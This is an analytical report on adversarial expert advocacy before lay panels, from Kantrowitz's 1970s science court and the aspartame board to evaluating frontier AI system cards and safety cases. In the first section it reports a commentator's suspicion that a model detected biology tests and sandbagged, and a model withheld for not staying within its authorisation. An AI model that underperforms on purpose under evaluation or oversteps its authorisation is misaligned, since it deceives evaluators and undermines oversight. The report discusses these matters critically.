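# Opposing experts before lay deciders: from the 1970s science court to frontier AI safety evidence

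## Why lay deciders depend on experts, and what an opposing expert could change

In a hypothetical case, a panel of 24 citizens has to advise a government on whether a company may release a new AI model. None of them works in machine learning, biology or computer security. They have a few days, and their only evidence is the company's own report, which describes tests of the model and concludes that the risk of catastrophe is low. Large AI developers do publish reports of this kind with their major releases.

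The 24 are lay deciders. A lay decider is a person or panel that must decide a question without expertise in the relevant field, such as a minister, a juror or a citizen chosen by lottery. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) describes people in this position as novices. They either have no opinions in the field or have too little confidence in their opinions to judge an expert by them, and they lack the time, money or ability to become experts before the decision is due. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had concluded that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman disagrees in part, because he thinks a layperson can sometimes have good reasons for trusting one expert over another without sharing either expert's technical reasons.

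Adversarial advocacy is an attempt to supply such reasons. Each side of a dispute has a committed advocate, who argues for it and may challenge the other side. Common-law courts have long worked this way, and since 1967 several people have tried to extend the method to disputes over science and technology. The question here is whether it could make a panel like the 24 depend less on what the company tells them.

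### Four points at which the panel depends on the developer

The company's report in the example is a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards at release. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its *Claude 4.1 System Card* that the purpose of a system card is to provide transparency and information about what a model can and cannot do. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, runs from training data and the company's internal use of the models to biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, the models' capacity to speed up AI research, and the safeguards against each danger. System cards are one kind of developer-supplied safety evidence, which includes all tests, reports and arguments about a model's risks that its developer produced or selected.

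Even when a system card is long and candid, the panel still depends on four of the developer's choices: which tests to run, which results to show, how to interpret them, and how to weigh the risk against the benefits. This division is original to this report, and later sections use it because a remedy that helps with one choice may do nothing for another.

The choice of tests comes before everything else, and a lay reader can hardly judge it, because only someone who knows what other laboratories measure would notice that a test is missing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *GPT 5.5*, asked that every laboratory run all the tests that any laboratory runs, partly so that outsiders could compare models. He also doubted that the tests in OpenAI's system card for that model would have caught a new dangerous capability, though he judged from other signs that the model was unlikely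 to have one. The 24 citizens lack the experience with system cards that this kind of judgement requires.

Lay deciders also depend on the company's choice of which results to report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model matches or beats two of the company's other models on all the cyber evaluations "we report in this system card". This careful qualification may conceal nothing, but a reader who has only the card cannot tell whether the company ran other evaluations and left them out. Anthropic (2026) also publishes short summaries of each model on its Transparency Hub, which it describes as accessible highlights of longer technical assessments. A panel with time only for the summary would rely on the company's judgment of what matters twice, first in what the assessment includes and then in what the summary takes from it.

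Even complete results need interpretation. OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz reads them in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, showed very little progress over the previous model. OpenAI's card for the model also covers outside evaluations, in which Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found some gains and some losses, and two experts thought the model weak at devising threats. Mowshowitz guesses that the model detected the tests and performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the tests. The rest is about what the scores mean, since a low score alone can't show whether a model is weak or is capable but underperforms under observation. Anthropic faces similar disputes. In thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz rejects the company's conclusion that its model had not crossed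 one of its autonomy thresholds.

Weighing risk against benefit differs from the other three because expertise alone cannot complete it. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on computer-security tasks without its additional production safeguards. The model helped with legitimate and dual-use tasks more often than the others in the comparison, but it refused malicious requests less often. No fact of computer science determines whether the gain is worth the loss, and 24 citizens have as good a claim to an opinion on that as the company's staff. In practice, the company decides first. CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not stay reliably enough within its authorisation. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness"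 when a task becomes difficult. The decision was cautious, but OpenAI set the standard, measured the model against it and decided how much usefulness to give up. Developers also supply much of the evidence of benefit. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, OpenAI says it believes Astra is the best model in the world for scientists.

A different kind of document, the safety case, would reveal more of this reasoning. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their example, the objective is that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even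 if it tries. The evidence consists of test results and reports from outside testers who attacked the model. The scope specifies who may use the model and under which safeguards, and allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt it and connect it to tools. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system is treated as unsafe until the argument is convincing.

A safety case gives a panel more than a system card does because the developer has to explain why its tests suffice. A critic can then attack the stated premises and ask, for instance, why a model that fails the chosen tests could not cause the harm by some other route. The panel still depends on experts, since the developer normally writes the safety case and a third party reviews it before it reaches the decision-makers. Buhl and colleagues also report the criticism that safety cases create false assurance, because a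 sound one is very hard to write and review. Developers do not claim to have reached the standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

### Three ways to inform a lay panel

Someone has to explain such documents to the 24. The organisers could arrange a single briefing, commission a committee of experts to report its consensus, or invite opposing advocates. What separates these is mainly the kind of evidence that each gives a layperson about whom to believe. Goldman lists five kinds:

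- the arguments that rival experts make for their own views and against each other's
- the agreement of further experts with one side or the other
- appraisals of the experts by other experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past record

A single briefing, in which one expert or organisation explains the whole matter, is cheap and easy to follow. If the developer gives it, the panel can look at the briefer's credentials and perhaps past record, and it knows that the company has an interest in release. Knowing this gives the panel a reason to discount the whole briefing somewhat, but does not help it identify the particular claim that deserves discounting. An independent briefer would not have this interest, but the panel would still have no other account to compare the briefing with.

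How much a committee's consensus adds to one expert's opinion depends on how its members reached it. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers is little more evidence than the word of one. Experts on a safety committee are not disciples, but if they all work from the same developer's data, their agreement is little evidence that the data are complete. A committee also hides its reasoning. The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk, in Undark's interview *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, describes a norm under which scientists argue in private and then present a united front. Her example is from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when American officials unanimously advised against masks while scientists were still debating the evidence among themselves. She thinks this made the public less ready to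 trust the reversal in April 2020.

One argument for keeping scientists' disagreements private is that people who watch them may conclude that scientists know nothing. Pamuk accepts this risk but replies that the audience also sees how far the disagreement extends. In a public dispute over vaccines, she says, scientists do not claim that vaccines are ineffective, so the audience can learn what they actually disagree about. She thinks an overstated consensus that later turns out to be wrong damages trust more than an early admission of doubt.

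Opposing advocates give the panel the first item on Goldman's list, the arguments of rivals who answer each other. They typically use cross-examination, in which the opposing side, or in many citizens' juries the jurors, questions a witness to expose weaknesses. In Pamuk's own proposal, scientists defend two competing policies and question one another before randomly selected citizens, who then choose between them. She adds that the citizens would need to understand basic science better than many people now do, though they would need nothing close to a doctorate.

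### The hope and the worry

The hope is that an opposing expert would have a stronger incentive to expose flaws. A company that briefs a panel has little reason to look for flaws in its own report, and a committee member may drop an objection so that the committee can agree on a text. An advocate who wants to win has a strong reason to find the other side's errors and show them to the people deciding. The panel then has to follow an argument about a flaw, which is still hard, but more people can do that than find the flaw themselves.

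Goldman's distinction between esoteric and exoteric statements helps show when this could work. A layperson cannot check the truth of esoteric statements, which belong to the field of expertise, but may be able to check exoteric ones, which lie outside it. Whether a biology test is difficult enough to reveal a dangerous skill is an esoteric question. But 24 citizens can understand the question of whether the company switched its safeguards off for the test, or ran a second test and left it out of the report, and records could settle it. A capable cross-examiner will steer towards such questions.

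Some of the dispute will stay esoteric however good the questions are. For that part, Goldman proposes what he calls indirect argumentative justification. It applies when one expert has a rebuttal for every piece of evidence her opponent offers, while the opponent has none for hers. A listener who cannot judge whether the rebuttals are correct may still infer that the first expert probably knows more, since that would explain her performance, and that her conclusion is therefore more likely to be true. Goldman presents this only as a fallible sign.

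Both steps of that inference can fail, and the first failure is the familiar one in which the better speaker wins. A panel can tell that an advocate has answered but may be unable to tell a good answer from a confident but irrelevant one, so an advocate who always has something to say will look well informed. Goldman is wary of quick, smooth answers for this reason, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without having the expertise. He cites Scott Brewer's observation that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay a high price for it, and gives adversarial legal systems as an example. A large AI company could afford to pay for experts with a convincing demeanour.

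The other failure would remain even if nobody had any rhetorical training. The developer's witnesses will often know more about the model than their critics do, because they built it and have used it for months, and they may win the exchanges through that knowledge. But inferring that a witness is probably right because she knows more assumes that she uses her knowledge to reach the truth. If her employer wants to release the model, she may use it to defend a conclusion instead. The panel then has to weigh how well she argued against the evidence about her interests, and there is no formula for doing so.

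An opposing expert would also help more at some of the four points of dependence than at others. She can contest the developer's interpretation using only the published card, as Mowshowitz does, and she can offer the panel a different weighing of risks and benefits. If she knows the field, she can name tests that the developer should have run. She can also ask about results that the developer never published, but unless someone has the power to make the company hand over its records, the panel learns only what the company chooses to disclose.

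Who judges also matters. In the oldest of these formats, the science court proposed by the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, scientists argue a factual question before other scientists. *Science Court Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 1977) specifies judges with scientific training but no involvement in the disputed field, and "an analog of cross-examination" to expose weaknesses in factual claims. The court would recommend no policy. Kantrowitz intended its findings to help the lay deciders, officials and citizens, make informed decisions. Scientists from a neighbouring field should be harder to impress with polish than 24 members of the public, but the public still receives a statement from experts, although one that has survived open attack. Pamuk, who borrows the structure, objects that only scientists took part. Later formats used lay judges. In citizens' juries, a small panel chosen by lot hears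 witnesses over several days, and in some experiments two AI systems argue opposite answers before a human judge.

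## The science court proposal, 1967 to 1976

In 1967, before he proposed a court, Kantrowitz wanted a better way for governments to take scientific advice. They usually relied on advisory committees, whose members, he thought, often had preconceived ideas and were seldom accountable to the public. He presented his alternative to a congressional subcommittee on 16 March (Field, *Science Courts*) and published it that year in the journal *Science* as "Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment".

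### From advisory committee to court

The article dealt with what Kantrowitz called mixed decisions. These depend partly on science at the edge of what is known and partly on politics or morals, and governments have to make them before scientists reach a consensus. As the legal scholar Andrew Jurs recounts in *Science Court* (2010), Kantrowitz made three recommendations:

- Separate the scientific part of the decision from the political and moral part.
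- Separate the judge from the advocate, because someone who argues for one answer lacks the objectivity to choose between several.
- Publish the findings, so that other people can use them and the public can hold the judges to account.

The article attracted little debate. Over the next few years, two other writers worked on the same problem, and both influenced the later design.

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for factual questions that scientists cannot answer. One of his examples is the effect of weak radiation on mice, which nobody can measure because the experiment would need too many animals. Thirty roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, roughly the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies then accepted for people, would raise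 the rate by 0.5 per cent. Detecting that rise with 95 per cent confidence would require about 8 billion mice, and even 60 per cent confidence would require 195 million.

Weinberg thought scientists should settle the questions science can answer by their usual methods, and politicians should settle questions of value. For the remaining, trans-scientific questions, he thought adversary hearings were the best alternative, largely because they press scientists to admit where their knowledge ends. He found neither side in the dispute over low-level radiation quite willing to admit this. But he thought such hearings were a poor way to settle ordinary scientific questions, because they test witnesses' honesty better than their competence. That objection applies to any court meant to find scientific facts. A reply in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, argued that Weinberg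 should separate questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. The difference matters to officials because they could fund research on the second kind.

The sociologist Allan Mazur came to the problem through the same dispute. In *Disputes between Experts* (1973) he traced how two critics of nuclear power, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, raised their estimate of the harm if the whole American population received the radiation that federal guidelines allowed. In June 1970 they expected 32,000 extra cases of cancer and leukaemia a year. By March 1971 they thought the number might be closer to 100,000, and they had moved from calling for a five-year moratorium on new plants to demanding that plants release no radiation at all. Mazur regarded this hardening as normal in an intense controversy.

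Mazur doubted that ordinary peer review could settle the matter. Gofman and Tamplin assumed that radiation increases every kind of cancer, which most radiation biologists did not believe. Referees might therefore reject their work for taking the minority view on an ambiguous point, without showing that it was wrong. Mazur preferred to let the two sides attack each other's arguments before scientifically competent judges. In 1974 he circulated a plan for a trial, and the physicist Hans Bethe directed him to Kantrowitz, who had made a similar proposal years before.

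Kantrowitz's second article, "Controlling Technology Democratically", appeared in *American Scientist* in 1975. It kept the three recommendations and added cross-examination, so that each side's advocate could expose weaknesses in the other's position. Kantrowitz also asked for a standing body of distinguished people who would devote themselves to scientific judgement. In Jurs's account, these additions turned a temporary advisory panel into a permanent court. The name "science court", which Kantrowitz never liked, came from the journalist Daniel Greenberg, who used it in an unfriendly article in February 1976.

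### The 1976 procedure

Kantrowitz persuaded President Gerald Ford's administration to set up a task force on the idea. He chaired it, and Mazur was a member. *Science* published the task force's interim report in August 1976. A later reprint gives the title as *The Science Court Experiment* and credits the report to Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz (1976), although Mazur remembers that he and Kantrowitz wrote most of the draft.

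1. **Issue.** The organisers choose a policy question that the government has to decide and that depends on disputed science.
2. **Case managers.** Interested groups submit proposals to argue one side, and the court selects among them much as an agency selects contractors. The winner for each side becomes its case manager, the advocate who assembles and argues the case.
3. **Judges.** Scientific agencies jointly choose the judges, who are established scientists from fields next to the disputed one.
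4. **Referee.** A neutral referee runs the proceedings.
5. **Factual statements.** Each case manager submits a list of factual claims with supporting documents. The other side accepts or challenges each claim, and the referee tries to resolve differences that are only about wording.
6. **Hearing.** The case managers argue the remaining claims in public and cross-examine each other.
7. **Report.** The judges publish the statements that nobody contested, the contested statements with their findings, and the points on which the evidence allows no finding.

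The task force wanted the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research, to pay for a first case.

Looking back in *The Science Court* (1993), Mazur considered the exchange of statements the most important addition to the earlier designs. Before the hearing begins, it gives officials a useful list of facts that both sides accept. The hearing then deals only with the points still in dispute.

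The law professor James Martin (1979), in *Can Government Deal with Science?*, gave two reasons for borrowing the rest from the courts. The first was that scientists can wait indefinitely for a correct answer but governments often cannot, and courts are designed to give an answer that is final for the dispute at hand. The second was that cross-examination makes opponents respond to each other. Martin complained of reading two learned discussions with opposite results and no response in either to the other's arguments. An official given two such reports has no way to choose between them.

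This procedure mainly addresses one of the four developer choices a lay panel depends on, the interpretation of results. It deliberately leaves officials and citizens to weigh risk against benefit. An opposing case manager could also point out a missing test. But the published accounts of the procedure by Jurs, Mazur and Martin include no power to compel a party to disclose records it would rather keep. That gap may have seemed small when the argument was about published radiation studies, but it would matter much more if one side held most of the data.

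### Radiation and cancer as a worked example

Mazur illustrated the line between fact and policy with an example about radiation and cancer. Scientific judges might be able to say whether x cases of cancer would occur in a population that receives y amount of radiation, but they have no special authority to say whether society should accept those cases in exchange for electricity.

Suppose a government in the early 1970s had to decide whether to keep its guideline of 170 millirads a year, and a science court handled the factual questions. One case manager submits Gofman and Tamplin's claim that exposure at the guideline would cause 32,000 extra cases a year, and the other rejects it. If the referee stopped there, the judges would have to accept or reject the claim as a whole. Breaking the claim into its premises would be more useful.

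Both sides would probably accept that high doses of radiation cause cancer, so that statement would go on the agreed list. They would contest the premise that radiation increases all kinds of cancer, and the judges could make a finding on it after examining the data for each kind and listening to the cross-examination. The estimate also needs an assumption about how quickly the harm shrinks as the dose falls. Testing that assumption would raise the problem Weinberg illustrated with mice. He thought the problem was general, because measuring the effect of any hazard at very low levels usually takes an impossibly large experiment. The judges would have to report that they could make no finding on this assumption.

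The government would get a range for x instead of a single number. It would know that the range is wide because of one untested assumption, and that its own scientists could not remove the uncertainty soon. It would then decide how much risk to accept.

Martin warned that when scientists do not know the true value of a quantity, they still have to put some value into their model, and the choice implies a decision about how to act under ignorance. A cautious scientist might assume that harm is strictly proportional to dose because the assumption protects people if it is wrong. This is a reasonable policy, but an official who reads only the final figure will mistake it for a fact. Martin therefore wanted any such procedure to include identifying these assumptions and explaining how they affect the certainty of the answer.

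### Facts, values and the Syracuse exchange

Many critics questioned whether a science court could separate facts from values. Earl Callen, in a letter to *Science* in September 1976, doubted that anyone could separate the facts from the rest of a dispute as easily as the task force supposed. Barry Casper argued that someone has to choose which questions are significant, and that this choice generally depends on political and value judgements. He also thought that separating facts from values would be undesirable even if it succeeded, because an issue becomes important only through considerations that go beyond its facts. Pamuk, speaking to Undark, also singled out the strict division of facts and values in Kantrowitz's plan, and her own citizen version drops that division.

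Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, reply that the court does not need to separate facts from values completely. A factual statement can safely contain values that all the contending groups share, or values too subtle to affect a practical decision. The referee has to remove only the blatant ones.

They consider wording a more serious practical problem, because an expert under attack tends to phrase claims so that nobody can refute them. In their invented example, an opponent of apple juice says that drinking five gallons a year harms people. To reject this, the judges would need evidence of no effect on every conceivable illness, which they could never get, so their report would leave doubt about a harmless drink. In a real example, an opponent of supersonic aircraft wanted a science court to consider whether exhaust gases would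 reduce ozone by "up to 20 percent", a claim that even the smallest reduction would confirm.

The same problem would arise with an AI model. No test can refute a critic who says only that the model might be dangerous, and a developer who says it is incapable of serious harm would have to prove a negative. A referee would have to ask either of them for a narrower claim.

Mazur tested whether a referee could get opposing experts to compare their scientific positions point by point. Citizens' groups in upstate New York were opposing new high-voltage transmission lines, and two researchers at the Veterans Administration Hospital in Syracuse, Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, had warned in public hearings that the lines' electromagnetic fields might be hazardous. Four other experts were closely associated with the view that the fields were not hazardous. The two sides had almost no direct contact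 during the controversy from 1974 to 1977, and nobody had asked them to make such a comparison.

Acting as referee, Mazur wrote to all of them, presented himself as nonpartisan, enclosed an article about the science court and asked for help in drawing up a list of disputed facts. Most replied, some only after reminders. Becker and Marino alone produced a list. It had three claims:

- Fields of extremely low frequency can cause biological effects in people.
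- Fields from high-voltage lines are likely to do so.
- Nobody can show that any such effect is harmless.

Most of the pro-line experts called the list vague and untestable. "Biological effects" could mean almost anything, and "likely" set no threshold. To refute the first claim, they would have had to prove that the fields can never have an effect, and to refute the third, that there was no hazard at all.

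Becker and Marino then rewrote their claims to specify a 765-kilovolt line of a particular design and exposure for as little as five years. They claimed that people exposed in this way would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, biological stress, nervous and cardiovascular function, and behaviour. For each of these they named measurements, such as height, blood pressure, brain activity or reaction time. An opponent could now refute the claim by comparing exposed and unexposed people and finding no more difference than chance would produce.

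The replies were mixed. Two of the four pro-line experts found the new statement specific enough to disagree with. A third still thought it "almost impossible to judge". He wanted a stated field strength, a better-defined period of exposure and a complete list of measurements, so that Becker and Marino could not answer a negative result by asking for more measurements. The fourth did not comment. Mazur wrote in 1993 that the pro-line scientists generally found the revision much improved, which is somewhat more favorable than these replies were.

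The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Becker and Marino believed that one of their opponents thought weak fields could not produce any biological effect, but the opponent told Mazur that he did not hold that view. This is the only dispute described as settled in the 1981 account. Mazur later concluded from several small trials, including the one in Syracuse, that opposing experts find less factual disagreement than they or anyone else expected.

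The Syracuse trial is weak evidence. It involved two critics, four defenders and one controversy. The referee, a strong proponent of testing the science court, judged the exercise's success himself and published the result with the two critics. The trial tested only step 5 of the procedure, without judges or cross-examination, and no official used the result. Within those limits, it is an answer to Callen, because hostile experts did turn an untestable claim into one that evidence could refute, in response to their opponents' criticism.

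It is a much weaker reply to Casper. Opponents of the lines also objected that utilities could force farmers to sell land, and feared the lines would encourage new nuclear plants. Mazur had made health the subject of the exchange, so they could learn nothing from it about either issue. The revised claim was also only that exposed people would differ from others, with no direction or size specified. A lay decider would need both to decide whether the difference was a harm.

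The experts never debated, because once the list existed, the pro-line side refused to take part in a science court. One called the adversary approach "anti-science". Others worried that a hearing would give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility, that an untried procedure might go wrong, or that its judges might contradict the National Academy of Sciences. Mazur and his co-authors thought the refusal was largely political, since the pro-line experts could expect a public debate to help their critics more than themselves. Mazur later found the same reluctance in other disputes among those who were winning the policy fight.

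### Judges, advocates and official verdicts

Other critics accepted for the sake of argument that a court could isolate the facts, but doubted that it could judge them. Dorothy Nelkin, who studied scientific controversies, thought it impossible to select judges who had no predisposition. Richard Talbott saw a contradiction in the selection rule, because it excluded people with firm views on the technical dispute, and anyone competent to understand the dispute had probably formed such views.

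Kantrowitz's answer was to use judges from adjacent fields, who he thought would have fewer preconceived opinions. Mazur had given a more exact reason in 1973, that such judges are less likely to have already decided how to interpret the ambiguous points. But these more neutral judges also know less about the subject. A chemist on a panel about radiation biology can follow a statistical test, but she may not know which measurements the specialists distrust. She has to rely on the case managers for this, which makes her partly a lay decider.

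Casper saw no need for judges. He thought the task force underestimated existing decision-makers, who he believed could weigh the scientific facts in decisions that required no technical background. He also wanted the public involved much earlier. Mazur, too, eventually proposed a science court without judges.

The most important objection for the accuracy of decisions was to the use of opposing advocates. Abraham Sofaer, a law professor at Columbia, called adversarial procedure "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding truth. It emphasises fairness, neutrality and due process, but a hearing with all three can still reach a false conclusion. Albert Matheny and Bruce Williams also thought the proposal wrongly equated a fair hearing with an accurate one. They warned that a science court's results might acquire a "false validity" and limit further inquiry. Other critics said that advocates care more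 about winning than about the truth, and that the procedure is expensive.

Martin replied that the worst faults of legal fact-finding come from the social and political history of the courts, so a carefully planned institution might avoid them. He conceded much of the objection about cost. He thought the full court might suit only a few questions of great national importance, and that government agencies could use cheaper versions of the same procedures in their existing work.

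Neither side had measured accuracy. Mazur worried that judges might follow the better orator, and he named Gofman as an unusually persuasive speaker. In 1973 he had proposed a partial test, in which a university could hold several hearings on the same technical question, each with different advocates and judges. The procedure would clearly be faulty if the decisions diverged, while agreement would give some confidence that oratory had not decided them. Twenty years later he wrote that nobody yet knew whether a science court would work as intended.

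Even if the panels in that experiment had agreed, they could all have been wrong, especially if every advocate worked from the same incomplete data. To measure accuracy, an experimenter needs questions whose answers she knows but the judges do not.

The remaining objections were about what would happen after the judges reported. Before the task force held its public meeting, Barry Commoner, chairman of the Scientists' Institute for Public Information, called the plan "a very serious attempt to reintroduce authoritarianism in science." Others asked how a little-known scientist could challenge a ruling from a supreme court of science. Nelkin expected readers to treat the findings as definitive and overlook their qualifications. Critics also feared that funders would abandon researchers whose side had lost.

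The proposal had some protection against this, because the judges could not impose a policy and could decline to make a finding. Declining more often would threaten dissent less, but it would also give less help to an official who had to act. Don Scroggin, a Washington lawyer, proposed a conference that would end without a ruling. As Martin describes it, a referee would help the two sides write a joint paper that set out what they agreed on and why they disagreed about the rest. Scroggin held that general agreement is the only acceptable definition of a scientific fact. The joint paper would preserve the most useful product of the exchange, but lay deciders would still have to choose between experts on every point that remained in dispute.

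Jurs sums up the critics' view by quoting Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, that the proposal was "profoundly naive, internally inconsistent, and inherently unworkable". This was too sweeping for the exchange of factual statements, which had at least been tested on a small scale. There was no evidence yet on whether the judges and the hearing would work.

### Leesburg and the endorsements

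The task force presented its plan in September 1976 at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, sponsored by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation. About 250 people attended, including scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters. The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as the science court's best-known critic, but by Mazur's account, Kantrowitz persuaded her to endorse a trial run.

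Attendees disagreed about what the meeting had decided. Kantrowitz reported a general endorsement with notable exceptions. A reporter for *BioScience* thought the opponents were clearly in the minority, while *Nature*'s correspondent wrote that "nothing was really decided". The task force still intended to hold a test, and Kantrowitz suggested that money was the only obstacle left. Both candidates in that autumn's presidential election supported the principle.

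More support followed in January 1977, though accounts differ on who gave it. Jurs writes that 28 leading scientific organisations endorsed the test, including the American Chemical Society and the American Physical Society. But the 2 January *New York Times* headline he cites refers to "28 Leaders", and Mazur also credits the leaders of the major scientific societies, so the 28 were more likely individuals than organisations. A society's president can support an experiment without a vote of the members, so the endorsement may have committed the scientific community to less than Jurs's wording implies.

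Jimmy Carter succeeded Ford later that month. His White House had other priorities, though it was not hostile to the science court, and the plan for a federal test soon faded. The most prominent attempt to use the procedure came instead from the governor of Minnesota, where farmers were fighting another power line.

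## Attempts to hold a science court, 1977 to 1993

### The Minnesota power line

The Minnesota dispute was about where to put a high-voltage power line in the west of the state. Early in 1977 the new governor suggested a science court, and a preliminary grant paid for a mediator to negotiate with the utilities and the line's opponents. More money was probably available. Jurs cites a January 1977 *Business Week* report that the National Science Foundation was preparing to accept bids for a test case. The foundation would have considered a larger grant for Minnesota if both sides had agreed to a hearing, but they never did, and by the spring of 1978 the plan had stalled.

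Kantrowitz had expected a lack of money to be the obstacle, but in Minnesota it was a lack of consent. Jurs does not record the terms each side demanded, so we can't tell from his account which terms prevented agreement. Supporters of the science court said the dispute was already far advanced when the governor stepped in. This is a plausible explanation, because by then each side had a public position to defend and more to lose from an adverse finding.

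Barry Casper, who had criticised the proposal in 1976, and the political scientist Paul Wellstone argued in the *Hastings Center Report* in August 1978 that the episode proved a science court would never work. Kantrowitz replied in December that people in Minnesota had only threatened to use the procedure and had never actually used it.

The two sides were judging different things. Kantrowitz was right that the method remained untested, because a hearing that never took place can't show whether scientist judges would have reached correct findings about power lines. But an official who wants to use a science court must first get the parties to attend, and the Minnesota attempt failed to do that.

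Kantrowitz also claimed two successes. He said that the threat of a science court brought together the parties disputing routine breast X-rays for women under 50 to discuss the merits, and that professional societies then changed their official recommendation. He also said that the federal agency that preceded the Department of Energy had used the procedure itself to choose among designs for magnetic fusion reactors.

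Both claims come from the proposal's chief advocate. If he described the X-ray case correctly, it shows that experts who would rather not defend a policy at a public hearing may agree to discuss it elsewhere, but not that the new recommendation was better than the old one. The fusion case was also easier than Minnesota in one respect, because a single agency was evaluating the proposals and the competing teams presumably wanted its support.

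### The loss of White House support

The federal test had meanwhile lost its sponsor when Carter took office. Kantrowitz later blamed both politicians and scientists in Washington, writing that they had paid lip service to new procedures but would not help to create an institution that "might not be easy to control". His explanation is hard to check, and the same facts fit a more ordinary one, that a new administration dropped a project it had inherited from its political opponents.

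In 1980 the science court was still well enough known that Ronald Reagan, the Republican candidate, endorsed public discussion of controversial science, but nobody was seriously considering a federal one. In 1993 Mazur thought that demand for a science court had disappeared too. In the 1970s, challenges to technology had seemed to come from maverick scientists and frantic citizens. By the 1990s they came mostly from established environmental organisations that worked with Congress and the agencies. These disputes looked orderly, so policy analysts saw less need for a new institution, although Mazur did not think the disputes ended any better than before.

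### The aspartame board

The closest thing to a real science court was the Public Board of Inquiry at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves food additives and drugs in the United States. FDA rules allowed a panel of three scientists from outside the agency to hear a disputed approval in place of an administrative law judge. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, counted two uses of the board by 1985. The FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981) describes the first, which concerned the artificial sweetener aspartame.

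The manufacturer, G. D. Searle, won approval in July 1974 after submitting large amounts of its own safety data. John Olney, a psychiatrist at Washington University in St Louis, objected, as did James Turner, a lawyer, together with a consumer group. Olney had studied the toxic effects on animal brains of certain amino acids, including one of the two in aspartame. The objectors had a legal right to a formal hearing but agreed to give it up if the FDA set up a board of scientists instead. Searle agreed to delay sales in the meantime.

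Before the board could meet, the FDA came to doubt Searle's records. According to an FDA timeline, the agency's scientists called some of the company's studies questionable after an on-site investigation in late 1975. The agency suspended the approval and postponed the board. It then checked three of the 15 most important studies itself, while a group of university pathologists checked the other 12. The checks took more than two years, and the pathologists' report ran to 1,062 pages. According to a later summary by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, the pathologists found minor discrepancies but few, if any, that would significantly affect the results.

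Three scientists listening to testimony could not have done this work, because checking a company's reports against its laboratory records requires access to the records and months to read them. Searle approved the audit and had good reason to, since it could not sell aspartame until the FDA was satisfied.

Olney, Searle and the FDA's Bureau of Foods each nominated members for the board. The acting commissioner chose Walle Nauta, a brain scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as chairman, with Vernon Young, a nutritional biochemist from the same university, and Peter Lampert, a pathologist in San Diego. The original objection was about brain damage, but while the agency was drafting the questions, Olney, an outside expert, raised a second danger, brain tumours. The Bureau disagreed with his assessment, but the commissioner at the time added tumours to the agenda. A lay panel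 would find it very hard to widen an inquiry in this way without help.

The board sat for three full days in January and February 1980 and heard mainly from Olney, the Bureau and Searle. Scientists, not lawyers, asked all the questions, according to legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff's *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (1993).

The board sided with Searle and the Bureau on the question of brain damage. Phenylalanine, one of aspartame's two amino acids, can cause intellectual disability in an unborn child if the level in the mother's blood stays above about 50 micromoles per decilitre. A person weighing 60 kilograms would have to consume 600 sweetener tablets, or 24 litres of sweetened drink, at one sitting to reach that level. Searle had commissioned much of the clinical evidence during the years of delay, in response to the objections.

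Rats of the strain that Searle used sometimes develop brain tumours without treatment, and in three published studies this background rate was 0.09, 0.6 and 0.7 per cent. In Searle's studies even the untreated rats had a rate of about 2 per cent (7 of 356). The board thought the gap between Searle's rates and the published ones was too large for the key studies to be adequate evidence of safety. In one study it also saw a possible rise in tumours with the dose and signs that the tumours appeared earlier. In October 1980 it ruled that the data did not exclude a risk of brain tumours, and it withdrew approval until further animal tests had resolved the matter.

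The commissioner reversed this ruling in July 1981. He gave special weight to figures from the National Cancer Institute, which had found brain tumours in 2.2 per cent of untreated rats (8 of 368). These rats came from the same supplier as Searle's, and the same laboratory had taken part in the work. If about 2 per cent was normal for such rats, the right comparison was between Searle's treated and untreated animals, and he saw no sign of harm in that comparison. He argued that the apparent effect of dose depended largely on one early and unusual tumour, and that the board had made factual errors when it concluded that tumours appeared sooner.

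He also cited a Japanese study, in a different strain of rat, that arrived after the board had ruled. He acknowledged that the parties to the hearing had not critiqued it, but he thought its data supported him on their face. A hearing gives less protection if the final decider can add evidence that no opponent has attacked.

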